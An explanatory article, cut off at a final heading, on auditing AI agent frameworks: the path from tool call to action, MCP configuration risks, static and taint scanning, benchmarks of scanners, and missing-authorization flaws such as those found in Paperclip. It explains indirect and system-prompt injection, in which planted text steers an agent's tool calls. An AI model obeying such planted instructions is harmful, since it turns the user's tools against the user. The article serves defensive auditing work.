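# Security audits of AI agent frameworks: static scanning, proof-of-concept testing and coordinated disclosure

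## What an agent framework is and how an audit proceeds

An AI agent framework is software that connects a language model to tools, which are functions the model can call. On its own, a language model only produces text. When that text contains a tool call, the framework runs the function, which might read a file, fetch a web page, query a database or run a command on a user's computer.

Security researchers audit agent frameworks much as they audit web servers or password managers, because a mistake in the code can let an outsider read data or run commands that the owner never meant to allow. An audit is a structured search for such mistakes. It begins with source code and configuration files, and a successful one ends with a reproduced flaw, a fix from the maintainers and a public notice for users.

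### From a request to an effect

Suppose a user asks an assistant about the weather in New York. Before the question reaches the model, the framework has already collected a list of available tools. *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol's specification of a common interface between agents and tools, uses a weather tool as its example. The tool's entry has a name, a one-line description in English, and a schema, a formal statement of what the tool accepts, which here is a single piece of text giving a city or zip code. The framework gives the model this entry along with the user's question.

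The model then outputs a tool call, a piece of structured text that names the weather tool and fills in "New York" as the location. At this point nothing has happened outside the model. The orchestrating code, which is the part of the framework that sits between the model and the tools, parses the tool call, finds the function with the matching name and runs it. The function looks up the weather and returns a reading. The framework adds that reading to the text the model works from, and the model either writes an answer or outputs another tool call. Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026), in *ToFu*, a study of flaws in tools, write the path as a chain:

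input → model → tool call → orchestrator → tool → action or output

A weather query carries little risk, but if the tool opens files instead, the same path leads to the user's disk.

The schema gives less protection than it seems to, because it fixes the form of an argument without checking that the value is safe. A city, a file path, a web address and a database query can all be plain text. Ananto and colleagues give the example of a tool whose description limits it to files in one workspace. If the code behind the tool never enforces that limit, a well-formed call can open a file elsewhere and return normally.

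A well-formed tool call doesn't show whether its arguments came from the user's request or from text in a web page that the agent fetched. Ananto and colleagues showed that in six orchestration layers, including LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI, a person who supplies text to the model can control which tool is called and with what arguments. They conclude that a tool must treat every argument from a model as untrusted.

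### MCP servers and the files that grant them access

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, lets developers connect agents to tools without writing separate code for every pairing. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes it as the de facto standard for these connections. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this protocol. It may run on the user's own machine or on a remote one.

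The application the user sees is the host. It creates one client for each server, and each client talks to its own server only. In the Model Context Protocol's design the host keeps the full conversation, enforces permissions and asks for the user's consent, while a server receives only the information it needs. (Vocabulary varies between documents. The NSA applies the word "orchestrator" to the MCP server, whereas Ananto and colleagues apply it to the framework code that dispatches tool calls.)

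The protocol is also still changing, so older guidance may not cover its current design. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol itself. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping cart, now issues an identifier that later calls pass back as an ordinary argument. The Model Context Protocol advises servers with logins to check on every call that the caller is authorized to use that identifier. Developers can forget this check, and the NSA's guidance, from May, predates the revision.

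A server gets its access from a configuration file. The Model Context Protocol's guide to local servers gives an example for a file-handling server, with an entry that lists the server's name, the command that starts it, the package to download, and the folders it may use, which are the user's desktop and downloads. The guide warns that the server runs with the permissions of the user's account and can do anything to files that the user can do by hand. Only the server's own code restricts it to the listed folders, so one error in that code can expose everything else in the account.

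Anthropic's *MCP quickstart*, written for its coding agent Claude Code, describes a configuration file that a team keeps in its shared code repository and that lists servers for the agent to connect to. When a colleague copies the repository and starts the agent, it asks them to approve the servers before connecting. The same file has a field for settings such as API keys, which are secret strings that give a program access to an online service. An auditor reads these files as carefully as source code because one line can start a program on each team member's machine after a single approval by that person, and any key saved in the file is included in every copy of the repository.

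### Why this code attracts auditors

Agent frameworks hold credentials, run commands and take in text from strangers, a combination found in few other programs on a personal computer. One example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that browses the web, manages files and executes code on its user's machine. In *What OpenClaw reveals about agentic AI security risks*, Ristig and Hill (2026) repeat security researchers' warning about a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, contact with untrusted content, and a means of sending data out. They count more than 255 published security advisories for OpenClaw, many of them tied to command execution and to keys stored in plain text. The count is high partly because OpenClaw quickly drew researchers' attention, having become the most-starred project on the code-hosting site GitHub within weeks of its launch.

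A survey across many projects gives a better idea of how common the problem is. Ananto and colleagues tested 3,405 tools on 273 open-source Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers and verified bugs in 343 tools (10%) on 118 servers (43%). They counted any breach of a security property implied by a tool's own documentation, a broader definition than some maintainers would accept. Still, MCP requires servers to validate all tool inputs. The NSA points out that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles, so validation depends on each developer.

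Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts instructions in text that a model will process, so that the model acts on them. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in material that the agent fetches while it works, such as a web page, a document or the output of a tool.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) traces indirect prompt injection to a fault in how developers build agents. An agent should give the developer's instructions the highest priority, followed by the operator's, the user's, and finally material from the environment, such as tool output. Most agents feed tool output back to the model without marking it as less trustworthy, so the model can give it as much weight as the developer's instructions.

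### Auditing the code and testing the model

A test of the model measures how often hostile text can get it to request something harmful. This rate can change with the wording of the attack or with the next version of the model. A code audit examines what happens once the harmful request arrives. For example, a file tool that opens any path will do so whichever model calls it.

Ananto and colleagues treat every argument that fits the schema as potentially hostile and test the tool against it. They leave the question of how an attacker would deliver such an argument for separate work. A tool's failure on a hostile argument therefore does not yet prove that an outsider can get that argument to it.

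Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, collected 2,888 published vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components. Five researchers reviewed them by hand and found only 41 whose exploitation requires a language model to do something. In a more typical flaw, found in Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library, opening a malicious model file could run an attacker's code without the model generating any text.

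The 41 is probably an undercount, because the reviewers left out doubtful cases. The sample also includes libraries for building and loading models, and the share may well be higher in agent frameworks alone. Ma and colleagues report that 51.2 per cent of the flaws that do involve the model carry the top severity rating. One flaw involving the model was in Langroid, an agent framework, where an attacker could induce the agent to write a malicious expression into a query plan, which the program then evaluated as code. Even there, the dangerous step was ordinary software running untrusted text, which a code audit can find.

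### Basic vocabulary

MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition in software, firmware, hardware or a service that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of weakness types, each with a number. CWE-798, for instance, covers passwords and keys that a developer has written directly into a product.

A vulnerability is a weakness in a particular product that someone can exploit. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and also refer to conditions that allow a breach of an "explicit or implicit security policy". The word "implicit" leaves room for argument, since many projects never write down what their software should prevent. Behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability.

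The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program assigns public identifiers to individual vulnerabilities. For example, according to the NSA, CVE-2025-49596 refers to a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers, that let attackers run code on the affected machine and was fixed in version 0.14.1.

A security advisory is a notice, usually from the maintainers, that describes a vulnerability and lists the affected and fixed versions. It may not have a CVE identifier. Ristig and Hill report that OpenClaw's disclosures came faster than the CVE process could assign identifiers, so counting only CVEs would make the project look safer than it was.

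The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. The score combines ratings of how an attacker reaches the flaw, whether the attack needs a login or a user's help, and how much damage it does. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. The base score, which most advisories quote, does not measure how likely an attack is.

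Six types of flaw come up again and again in agent frameworks:

- Command injection (CWE-78): outside text becomes part of a command that the operating system runs.
- Path traversal (CWE-22): a file name leads the program out of the folder it should stay in.
- Server-side request forgery (CWE-918): an outsider chooses the address a server contacts, and so reaches systems that only the server can see.
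- Unsafe code evaluation (CWE-94 and CWE-95): the program takes text that should be data and runs it as code.
- Missing authentication (CWE-306): the program carries out a sensitive action without checking who is asking.
- Exposed credentials (CWE-798 where they sit in the source code): passwords or keys lie where outsiders can read them.

All of these are older than language models, but the mix changes when a model is involved. Ma and colleagues found that four injection and code-execution types made up 65.9 per cent of the flaws that need a model, while path traversal and faults in handling web requests were prominent among the rest.

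### The stages of an audit

The number of candidate vulnerabilities usually shrinks, often by a lot, between the first scan and the last report, so a count of "vulnerabilities" means little unless the reader knows which stage it comes from. For example, a hypothetical MCP server might have a tool that reads files from one permitted folder.

1. Scope. The auditor starts with a product and decides which version and components to examine, what the software is meant to prevent, and who the attacker is. Out comes a written rule to test against: here, that nobody who supplies text to the agent can make the tool read a file outside the folder.
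2. Scan. Source code and configuration go in, and alerts come out. An alert is a possible flaw that nobody has confirmed. Static scanning searches the code without running it, and may include taint analysis, which traces whether data an attacker can influence reaches a dangerous operation. In the example, a scanner flags that the path argument reaches the call that opens files.
3. Review. A person, or a model working as a reviewer, takes the alerts and reads the surrounding code, looking also for missing checks that no rule flagged. The product is a shorter list of suspected flaws, each with an account of how it would work. The reviewers in Ma and colleagues' study first identified the entry point an attacker controls, then reconstructed the route from there to the vulnerable operation. For the file tool, the reviewer might find a check on the path that some inputs can slip past.
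4. Proof of concept (PoC). One suspected flaw goes in. The result is a harmless, repeatable demonstration, or a failed attempt that sends the auditor back to the code. On a test machine, the auditor puts a marker file outside the permitted folder and tries to make the tool read it.
5. Verification. The auditor takes the demonstration and its records and applies an oracle, the test that decides from what happened at run time whether the software broke the rule. A log showing that the tool opened the marker file would settle it. The auditor also has to rule out intended behaviour, meaning a powerful action that the software is documented to perform. What survives is a verified finding.
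6. Report. The verified finding goes privately to the maintainers, with the affected version, the steps to reproduce it and the likely harm. The hoped-for output is a fix.
7. Publication. Once a fix exists or an agreed waiting period has run out, the maintainers or the auditor publish an advisory, often with a CVE record. The CVE Program requires such a record to name at least one affected product and, where the publisher can determine it, the type or cause of the flaw.

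Not every audit follows this order. Ananto and colleagues skip the scan for known patterns. They start from each tool's description, work out what every argument should mean, and then test whether the code matches. This method can catch errors that fit no known pattern, but it depends on the developer having written down the intended behavior.

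## How static rules find suspect code

A static rule describes a kind of code that has caused security problems before. A scanner searches a program's files for code that fits the rule and reports each match. The simplest rules match characters on a single line, while the most powerful track a value through many functions. More powerful rules take more computing time and rely on more assumptions about what each piece of code does.

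The short Python tool below will serve as an example throughout. It gives a model the first 20 lines of a file.

```python
@tool
def preview(filename: str) -> str:
    command = "head -n 20 " + filename
    result = subprocess.run(command, shell=True,
                            capture_output=True, text=True)
    return result.stdout
```

The `@tool` marker registers the function with the agent framework, so the model can call it and choose the file name. The function adds that name to a command and passes the whole text to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Some characters have a special meaning to the shell, so a malicious file name can add a second command, a flaw called command injection (CWE-78).

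### Text patterns

A text rule searches for characters. To find the flaw in `preview`, an auditor might search for `shell=True`, the setting that sends the command to the shell. The search takes almost no time and works on code in any programming language. But it also matches a comment that warns against the setting, and it misses code with spaces around the equals sign unless the rule allows for them.

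Text rules do best with things that have a fixed appearance, such as API keys, many of which begin with a known prefix. Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Audit*, describe a scanner of that name for agent code, which looks for keys and other credentials with more than 40 patterns. For each match it then computes the Shannon entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the characters are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

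Here pᵢ is the i-th distinct character's share of the text. Sixteen copies of x have an entropy of 0, and sixteen different characters have an entropy of 4 bits. A low value suggests a placeholder from an example, so the scanner drops the match. The scanner also lowers its confidence in matches from test and example files. This removes many false matches, though it can hide a real key that someone pasted into a test.

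### Syntax trees

A scanner can also parse the code into a syntax tree, which represents the code's nested structure. In the tree for `preview`, one node is a call to `subprocess.run`, with an argument below it named `shell` whose value is `True`. A syntax rule describes that arrangement, so spacing and line breaks no longer matter, and a comment can't trigger the rule.

Bandit, an open-source scanner for Python, finds suspect code by matching patterns. Semgrep, which covers more than 30 languages, lets auditors write a rule as a fragment of code with blanks.

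A syntax match doesn't show where a command came from. A rule that looks only for `shell=True` would raise the same alert even if the developer had fixed the file name in the code, so that no outsider could influence the command. Some researchers try to close this gap by checking variable names. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ClawAudit, a set of rules for the agent OpenClaw. Most of these rules use a variable's name to determine whether an attacker might control it. On OpenClaw's current code, these rules also matched trusted values, such as settings that the operator had chosen.

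### Taint analysis within one function

Taint analysis traces where a value came from. For `preview`, it has four steps.

1. Mark the sources, the places where untrusted data enters. `filename` is a source because the model chooses it.
2. Build the data-flow graph. Each node is a value at one point in the program, and an edge joins two nodes if data can pass from the first to the second. Here the graph runs from `filename` to `command` to the first argument of `subprocess.run`.
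3. Search for paths to sinks, the dangerous operations. Agent Audit uses breadth-first search, which visits every node one edge away from a source, then every node two edges away, and so on. It reaches the call to `subprocess.run` in two steps.
4. Discount any path that passes through a sanitiser, a check or conversion that makes the data safe. Python's `shlex.quote` is one. It wraps a text so that the shell reads it as a single plain argument.

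In the strict version of the algorithm, the last step deletes every sanitiser from the graph. The scanner then raises an alert for each sink that still has a path from a source. It can print that path with the alert, so the reviewer does not have to reconstruct it.

The accuracy of the result depends on the graph. According to Semgrep's documentation, taint passes by default through assignments, operators and function calls, from the inputs to the output. Other routes need a "propagator", an extra rule that adds an edge to the graph. In an example from Semgrep, a program puts untrusted text into a set, takes it out and passes it to a sink. The scanner reports nothing until someone writes a propagator for the operation that adds items to the set. Custom propagators are a feature of the paid version.

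CodeQL, the analysis engine behind GitHub's code-scanning service, has had similar gaps. In September 2026 GitHub (2026) added taint flow through `extend` and `insert`, two ways of putting items into a Python list. CodeQL already covered `append`. Before that release, CodeQL could have missed a tool that gathered its command arguments with `extend`, even though it would have flagged the same tool using `append`.

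A static rule can miss a flaw because of a missing edge or because it wrongly trusts a sanitiser. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.2 adds Swift 6.3.3 and Kotlin 2.4.10 support* (2026) reports that CodeQL no longer treats a Java function for extracting a file's name as a complete sanitiser for path traversal, because the function can leave in place the ".." that stands for the parent folder. The same release made this change for a similar Go function. Before then, CodeQL could omit a real flaw from its results because the data had passed through one of these functions.

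A sanitiser also protects against only a particular danger. If the developer of `preview` wraps the file name in `shlex.quote`, the name can no longer start a second command, but it can still point to a file in another folder, and the tool will show the model any file the user's account can read.

CodeQL ties each sanitiser to a type of vulnerability. According to GitHub's *CodeQL now supports sanitizers and validators in models-as-data* (2026), auditors can declare a project's own safety functions in a settings file, where they previously had to write CodeQL code. A "barrier" is a function whose output counts as clean. A "barrier guard" is a function that checks whether a value is safe, and taint stops only on the branch where the value passes the check. These declarations reduce false alarms, but a wrong one silences alerts across the whole project, so readers of an audit have reason to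 ask what the auditors declared.

### Taint analysis across functions

Suppose the developer moves the shell call into a helper function, `run_command`, and `preview` now passes its command there. An analysis that examines one function at a time finds a source in `preview` but no sink. It finds a sink in `run_command`, but nothing there indicates that the text came from a model.

Analysis across functions joins the two graphs by adding an edge from the argument in each call to the matching parameter of the called function, and another from the returned value back to the caller. This restores the path from `filename` to the shell.

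Only the paid version of Semgrep follows data from one function to another. One setting does this within a file, and another does it across files for some of the supported languages. For analysis across files, Semgrep advises at least 4 GB of memory per processor core, and preferably 8 GB.

CodeQL turns a program into a database, which auditors search with queries. In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) ran CodeQL and another tool, Joern, on 222 open-source MCP servers written in Python. Joern combines a program's syntax tree, the order in which its statements can run and the dependencies between its values in a single graph. Together, these tools and a third scanner run on some of the servers flagged at least one recognised type of weakness in 191 servers (86%). That figure counts what scanners flagged, so it isn't comparable with the 43% of servers in which Ananto and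 colleagues verified bugs.

The more powerful queries can fail to finish on large programs. Zhang, Li and colleagues ran CodeQL's 104 extended security queries for JavaScript on OpenClaw's 16,433 source files, with a limit of four hours per query. Twenty-one produced no result, including the ones for command injection and server-side request forgery. The researchers note that the problem may be specific to this program and time limit. Even so, a lack of command-injection alerts is little evidence that a large agent is safe unless the auditor confirms that the query finished.

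Agent frameworks also pose a problem that more computing power won't solve. The orchestrating code looks up each tool by name while the program runs, so the source code may contain no direct call to `preview`, which leaves the graph with no edge to follow. Rule writers get around this by treating the tool's own parameters as sources.

### What agent code adds to the rules

For a traditional web application, the usual source is a browser request. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *MCPGuard* that this is too narrow for MCP servers, which receive arguments generated by a model. Some servers pass these arguments without validation to functions that evaluate code or run commands, or paste them into database queries.

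Commercial scanners began to cover MCP servers before the research tools of 2026. In *Snyk Code*, Roth (2025) announced that from July 2025 the scanner would trace data from the entry points of MCP servers built with common Java, JavaScript and Python libraries. Model output can also reach a dangerous operation without passing through a tool, for instance when a program asks a model for a formula and evaluates the reply. AWS's *April 2026 change log* (2026) lists a Python rule for this. The rule treats output from more than ten model providers as a source and has over 35 patterns for sinks, including code evaluation, shell commands and database calls.

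Zhang, Li and colleagues also list retrieved documents, stored memories, files in the user's workspace and the descriptions of skills (add-on packages for an agent) as possible sources. Their own rules do not provide full tracking of all these sources, which the researchers propose as future work.

#### Prompts as sinks

The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. If a program builds it partly from a user's text, the user can write instructions that carry the developer's authority. A scanner can treat the system prompt as a sink and search for paths from user input to it, as it does for other sinks.

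GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026) announced a query in July to detect prompt injection in JavaScript and TypeScript code. GitHub's *System prompt injection* gives the example of a chat program that reads a "persona" from a web request and inserts it into the system prompt. One fix is to accept only personas from a fixed list, such as pirate, teacher or poet. Another is to put the persona in a message marked as coming from the user. The query also covers tool descriptions, since the model reads those as trusted text too.

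This weakness now has its own entry, *CWE-1427*, in MITRE's public catalogue. GitHub gives the query a security severity of 7.8 and labels its precision "high". An alert still needs more follow-up than one for a path into a shell, because this path ends in text that a model reads, and the harm depends on how the model responds and what its tools can do. Moving the persona into a user message helps only as far as the model gives such messages less weight.

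#### Permissions in configuration files

An MCP configuration file contains settings and no program logic, so there is no flow of data to trace. A rule for these files checks individual facts. Agent Audit parses nine configuration formats, including those of Claude Desktop, VS Code and Cursor, and has seven rules for permissions and settings. They flag:

- access to too much of the file system
- servers from unverified sources
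- sensitive values passed to a server as settings
- a missing sandbox (a barrier that confines a program)
- missing authentication
- problems in a tool's schema
- an excessive number of servers

Four more rules concern hostile or altered servers. One flags two servers that offer tools with confusingly similar names, and another flags tool descriptions that contain instructions to the model.

Smaller tools run similar checks. The *mcpscan-cli* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists alerts for "wildcard" permissions that let an agent run any command and for settings that skip the user's approval. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) presents a scanner that reads a server's code and tool descriptions and reports what the tools could do.

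A permission rule cannot establish whether the owner needs the permission. A backup agent, for example, may need to read an entire disk. Many configuration alerts therefore describe intended behaviour, and a person has to judge whether the access is excessive for the task.

### Agent Audit in detail

Agent Audit shows how these kinds of rule fit together in one program. It has four scanners, which run in parallel:

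- The Python scanner combines syntax matching with taint analysis inside single functions.
- The secret scanner searches all files for credentials.
- The MCP configuration scanner checks the settings described above.
- The privilege scanner looks for excessive rights on the computer, such as administrator commands that need no password.

A shared engine sorts 73 patterns into 57 rules, merges duplicates and gives each finding a confidence score. A finding inside a tool starts at 0.90 and a finding in any other function at 0.55, because a tool is where text from a model arrives. The Python scanner recognises tools from 12 patterns, including the `@tool` marker. If it detects a sanitiser, the engine multiplies the score by 0.20. The final score puts the finding in one of four bands:

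| Score | Band |
|---|---|
| 0.92 or above | Block: needs immediate action |
| 0.60 to just under 0.92 | Warn: probable problem |
| 0.30 to just under 0.60 | Information |
| Below 0.30 | Suppressed as a likely false alarm |

As it stands, `preview` has a path from its parameter to a shell command, inside a tool, with no sanitiser. Its score is 0.90, so the developer gets a warning. Now suppose the developer changes one line:

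```python
    command = "head -n 20 " + shlex.quote(filename)
```

The score drops to 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18, so the engine suppresses the finding. This is correct for command injection, but the tool can still open files it shouldn't.

In an ordinary function, the same two versions would score 0.55, which is in the information band, and 0.11, which the engine suppresses. The real scores may differ because Agent Audit makes more than 20 other adjustments to reduce false alarms.

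With these numbers, a plain command injection in a tool falls just short of the top band, so it counts as urgent only if another adjustment raises its score. The sanitiser factor effectively removes any finding it applies to, since it would reduce even a score of 1 to 0.20, below the 0.30 needed to appear in the results.

The choice of sanitisers therefore matters, and one of Agent Audit's is doubtful. Zhang, Nian and colleagues include `isinstance`, a Python function that checks a value's type. If `preview` checked only that the file name was text, the command injection would remain, but under the published rule the finding's score would fall to 0.18 and the finding would disappear.

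Agent Audit follows data only within a single function, which also affects its findings. If the developer moved the shell call into the helper `run_command`, the scanner would still flag it, because it treats the parameters of every function as sources. But the finding would start at 0.55 because the helper is an ordinary function, so reorganising the code would turn a warning into a note. If `preview` quoted the file name before calling the helper, the scanner would still flag the helper, because it does not follow the quoted text from one function to the other.

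Zhang, Nian and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also state that they set the thresholds by experiment, not from a formal model, so a score of 0.90 does not mean that nine in ten such findings are real. The scanner has only text patterns for JavaScript and TypeScript, so it is a poor fit for an agent such as OpenClaw. However, it scanned 22,009 lines of Python in 0.87 seconds, while Semgrep took 5.94 seconds.

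### How far to trust the benchmark

To compare Agent Audit with other scanners, Zhang, Nian and colleagues built a benchmark of 22 code and configuration samples in which experts marked 42 flaws. Some samples reproduce published vulnerabilities in the LangChain framework. Others copy patterns from production code or attacks on MCP configurations. An alert counts as correct if it gives the right file and line.

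The table shows how many flaws each tool found. The counts for the three groups are calculated from the percentages that Zhang, Nian and colleagues published.

| Group | Flaws | Agent Audit | Semgrep | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection and code execution | 19 | 19 | 9 | 11 |
| MCP and components | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Data and authentication | 14 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 42 | 40 | 10 | 11 |
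| False alarms | | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Agent Audit found 40 of 42 flaws, a recall of 95.2%, which was four times Semgrep's. 40 of its 46 alerts were correct, a precision of 87.0%.

The same people wrote Agent Audit and chose the benchmark, so the benchmark contains the kinds of flaw that Agent Audit's rules cover. Ten of the 42 flaws are in MCP configurations, for which neither Bandit nor Semgrep had working rules. The fairest comparison is on injection and code execution, which all three tools aim to find. Agent Audit's lead there shrinks to roughly two to one. That is still large, but a developer who already uses Bandit or Semgrep should expect a smaller gain on ordinary code flaws than the overall result suggests.

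Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The stated recall for Bandit is 29.7%, but 11 of 42 is 26.2%. The higher figure matches 11 of 37, and the results list only 26 misses for Bandit, which leaves five flaws unaccounted for. The results also include one flaw that only Bandit is said to have found, but Agent Audit missed only two flaws, both in the data and authentication group, where Bandit found nothing. The claim that Semgrep cannot analyse configuration files conflicts with another table in the same work, which lists partial support. None of this changes the ranking, but it is a reason to treat the exact percentages with care.

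All six false alarms came from the rules for MCP configurations. Those rules also found all ten configuration flaws, so about six in sixteen of their alerts were wrong. The other rules raised no false alarms, but that is unlikely to hold outside the benchmark. The samples are small and the researchers picked them because they contain flaws, whereas a real project has thousands of lines of harmless code that might set off a rule.

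### Semgrep and CodeQL on agent code

Semgrep has added rules for agents since that comparison, which first appeared in March 2026. Amador Artiles (2026), in *Getting Ready for Mythos with Semgrep*, lists three sets from May:

- 27 rules for applications built on AI models, covering prompt injection and tools with unrestricted access
- 186 "shadow AI" rules, which look for keys in the code, missing safety settings and insecure agent configurations in Cursor, Claude Code and Windsurf
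- 122 paid rules that search skill files for malicious content, such as instructions to steal credentials

The company gives no detection or false-alarm rates for any of these rule sets. Still, an auditor who runs Semgrep with them today is using a different tool from the one that found no configuration flaws in the benchmark.

CodeQL's main addition is the system-prompt query. It is in the default suite, which has 497 security queries according to GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 (2026-07-08)* (2026). The same release extended the list of functions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that count as prompt sinks. It also added an experimental query, useful for agents that fetch web addresses, that finds incomplete guards against server-side request forgery. These guards block private network addresses in the older format but let the same addresses through in a newer one.

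Zhang, Li and colleagues ran a better test of general-purpose rules, because they did not choose the flaws. They took 446 published advisories for OpenClaw and recovered the code from before each fix. They wrote ClawAudit's 47 Semgrep rules and 30 CodeQL queries from the 229 advisories published before April 2026, then tested the rules and queries once on the 217 published later.

| Rules | Semgrep: later advisories detected | CodeQL: later advisories detected |
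|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | 47 of 217 (21.7%) | 30 of 217 (13.8%) |
| With ClawAudit added | 145 of 217 (66.8%) | 163 of 217 (75.1%) |

Together, the two standard rule sets detected only 68 of the 217. Most of those rules target functions used by ordinary web applications, but an agent has its own functions for loading skills, building prompts and starting tools. The researchers used versions from December 2025 and February 2026, which did not include the newer agent rules.

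Scoring was lenient, because a tool got credit for an advisory if it raised any alert in a file that the fix had changed, even if the alert concerned something else. This favours rule sets that raise many alerts. ClawAudit raises thousands on the full program, and in a small hand check most of the alerts examined were false. The standard rules scored low even with lenient scoring, so that result is more reliable than ClawAudit's gains, which are probably real but smaller than they look. Those gains also come from a single project, whose later flaws may resemble its earlier ones more than they resemble another agent's.

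The improvement was greatest for flaws with a recognisable form, such as symlink following, in which a program opens what looks like a file in a permitted folder but is really a pointer to a file elsewhere. ClawAudit's rules detected 13 of the 15 cases in the full collection, while Semgrep's standard rules detected none.

CodeQL did better than Semgrep where safety depended on a check in a helper function, as with many authorization flaws. ClawAudit's Semgrep rules look for the check only in the code immediately around the dangerous operation, while its CodeQL queries look for a call to the check anywhere in the enclosing function.

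Neither tool did well on incomplete blocklists, such as a list of forbidden commands that leaves out a dangerous one. With ClawAudit added, Semgrep detected 6 of 16 such cases and CodeQL detected 8. The faulty code has the same form as correct code, so a rule can find the error only if someone first specifies what the list should contain.

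## Reviewing code for checks that are missing

Incomplete blocklists are one example of a missing check. Many flaws in agent frameworks occur because the code doesn't check whether a requester has permission for what they are requesting. To find these flaws, a reviewer has to work out which checks the program should contain.

### Why a rule for sinks misses them

*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) compares two functions from an invoicing application. Both require a login. The first pastes a search term into a database query, and taint analysis can trace the term from the request to the query. The second takes an invoice number from the request and returns that invoice. The login authenticates the user, but the function never checks authorization, in this case whether the invoice belongs to the user's account, so anyone who can log in can read every customer's invoices.

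A rule could flag the second function, since a value from the request reaches a query there too. But it would also flag every other function that looks up a record by number, many of which are harmless. The same lines would be correct in a company where everyone shares invoices, or in a program where code in another file already restricts the user to one account.

CodeQL and Semgrep have some authorization rules, which check whether a framework's usual guard is present. Duarte and colleagues ran both scanners on 30 published access-control flaws in web applications, and neither found any. Semgrep raised 6,398 alerts on the vulnerable versions, but only 66 pointed to the right files or routes, and none described the flaw.

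### How common these flaws are in AI packages

Costa sorted 1,352 advisories for Python packages from the first half of 2026 in *It's Not Just XSS Anymore*, written for Safety, a company that sells a vulnerability database. AI software accounted for 347 of the advisories, and roughly a third of those 347 were for flaws in authorization or authentication. The shares that *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) gives for a reference set of 13,199 GitHub advisories can serve as a rough baseline.

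| Type of flaw | AI packages | Reference set |
|---|---|---|
| Missing authorization | 12% | 5.4% |
| Missing authentication | 8% | 1.8% |
| Path traversal | 12% | 7.4% |
| Server-side request forgery | 9% | 5.4% |
| Code injection | 8% | 3.5% |

All five types are more common in the AI packages, but missing authentication stands out at more than four times the baseline.

Safety has a commercial interest in the result, because Costa argues that customers need curated data for flaws that pattern matching misses. The advisories are public, though, so others can repeat the count. A bigger problem is that one agent framework, PraisonAI, accounts for 120 of the 347 advisories. Costa confirmed that AI advisories were still growing with PraisonAI excluded, but didn't break down the remaining advisories by type, so the shares of each type may partly reflect a single project.

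A study of OpenClaw found a similar figure using different evidence. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) classified weaknesses described in Reddit posts and GitHub issues, and put 184 of 521 (35%) under access control, a broad category that includes exposed interfaces and excessive permissions.

### Comparing the checks on each entry point

Few projects document who may do what, so reviewers often infer the rules from the code. If a developer guarded an action in one place, they probably wanted it guarded everywhere. A consistency review applies this idea in four steps.

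1. Choose an action or a piece of data that needs protection.
2. List every entry point that reaches it, including imports, command-line tools and leftover test routes.
3. Beside each one, write the checks that run before the action. Some of these may be in shared code that runs earlier.
4. Compare the entries. A weaker check is a suspected flaw until someone finds a good reason for the difference.

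One example is Paperclip, an open-source program for running groups of AI agents. Its developers call each group a company, and one server can host several. By design, an agent's settings can include a command that the server runs when the agent wakes, so anyone who can add an agent and wake it can run code on the server.

Layani (2026), in *Breaking the Paperclip*, describes flaws that the security firm Oasis found there. The relevant entry points looked like this before the fix:

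| Entry point | Effect | Required privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Create a company | Makes a new company | Instance administrator |
| Import a new company | Makes a new company, with agents and their commands | Board-level access |
| Wake an agent | Runs the agent's command | Access to the agent's company |

An instance administrator controls the whole server, and board-level access is a lower privilege. The checks in the first two rows are inconsistent, though each looks reasonable on its own. Importing a company does everything that creating one does and more, yet it required a lower privilege.

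The lower privilege was also easy to get. By default, anyone could register without confirming an email address, and a new user could approve their own request for a board-level key. The import then gave that user access to the new company, so they also passed the check on waking an agent. An outsider with no account could therefore run commands on the server.

According to Layani, the import check treated an import as only moving data, when it also installed something that could run. The maintainers wrote one shared check for the import and its preview. Importing into a new company now requires an instance administrator, and importing into an existing company requires access to that company. They also added tests to keep the gap from reopening.

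The maintainers released the fix in April 2026, the same month as the public record of the flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2026-41679* (2026). Layani's account appeared in August. Some servers evidently stayed on old versions, because GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, lists a confirmed report of successful exploitation dated 17 August.

Oasis found two more problems in Paperclip, one of which was a set of routes without an adequate check. The server gave requests without a login the identity "no actor" and let them through, so each route had to reject them itself, and several didn't. One of these returned data from an agent's run to anyone who knew the run's identifier. This kind of flaw is quick to spot in a list of routes and their checks, because the space for the check is empty. Layani recommends refusing every request by default and keeping a short list of public exceptions.

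The last problem shows a limit of consistency review. In local mode, Paperclip gave administrator rights to every request that reached it on the developer's own machine. A hostile web page could make the developer's browser send such requests through DNS rebinding, in which a website's name is changed to point to the visitor's own computer. Every route trusted local requests in this way, so comparing routes would not have revealed the problem. When a check is missing everywhere, the reviewer needs an outside standard, such as the written rule from the scoping stage.

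### Reading what a check decides

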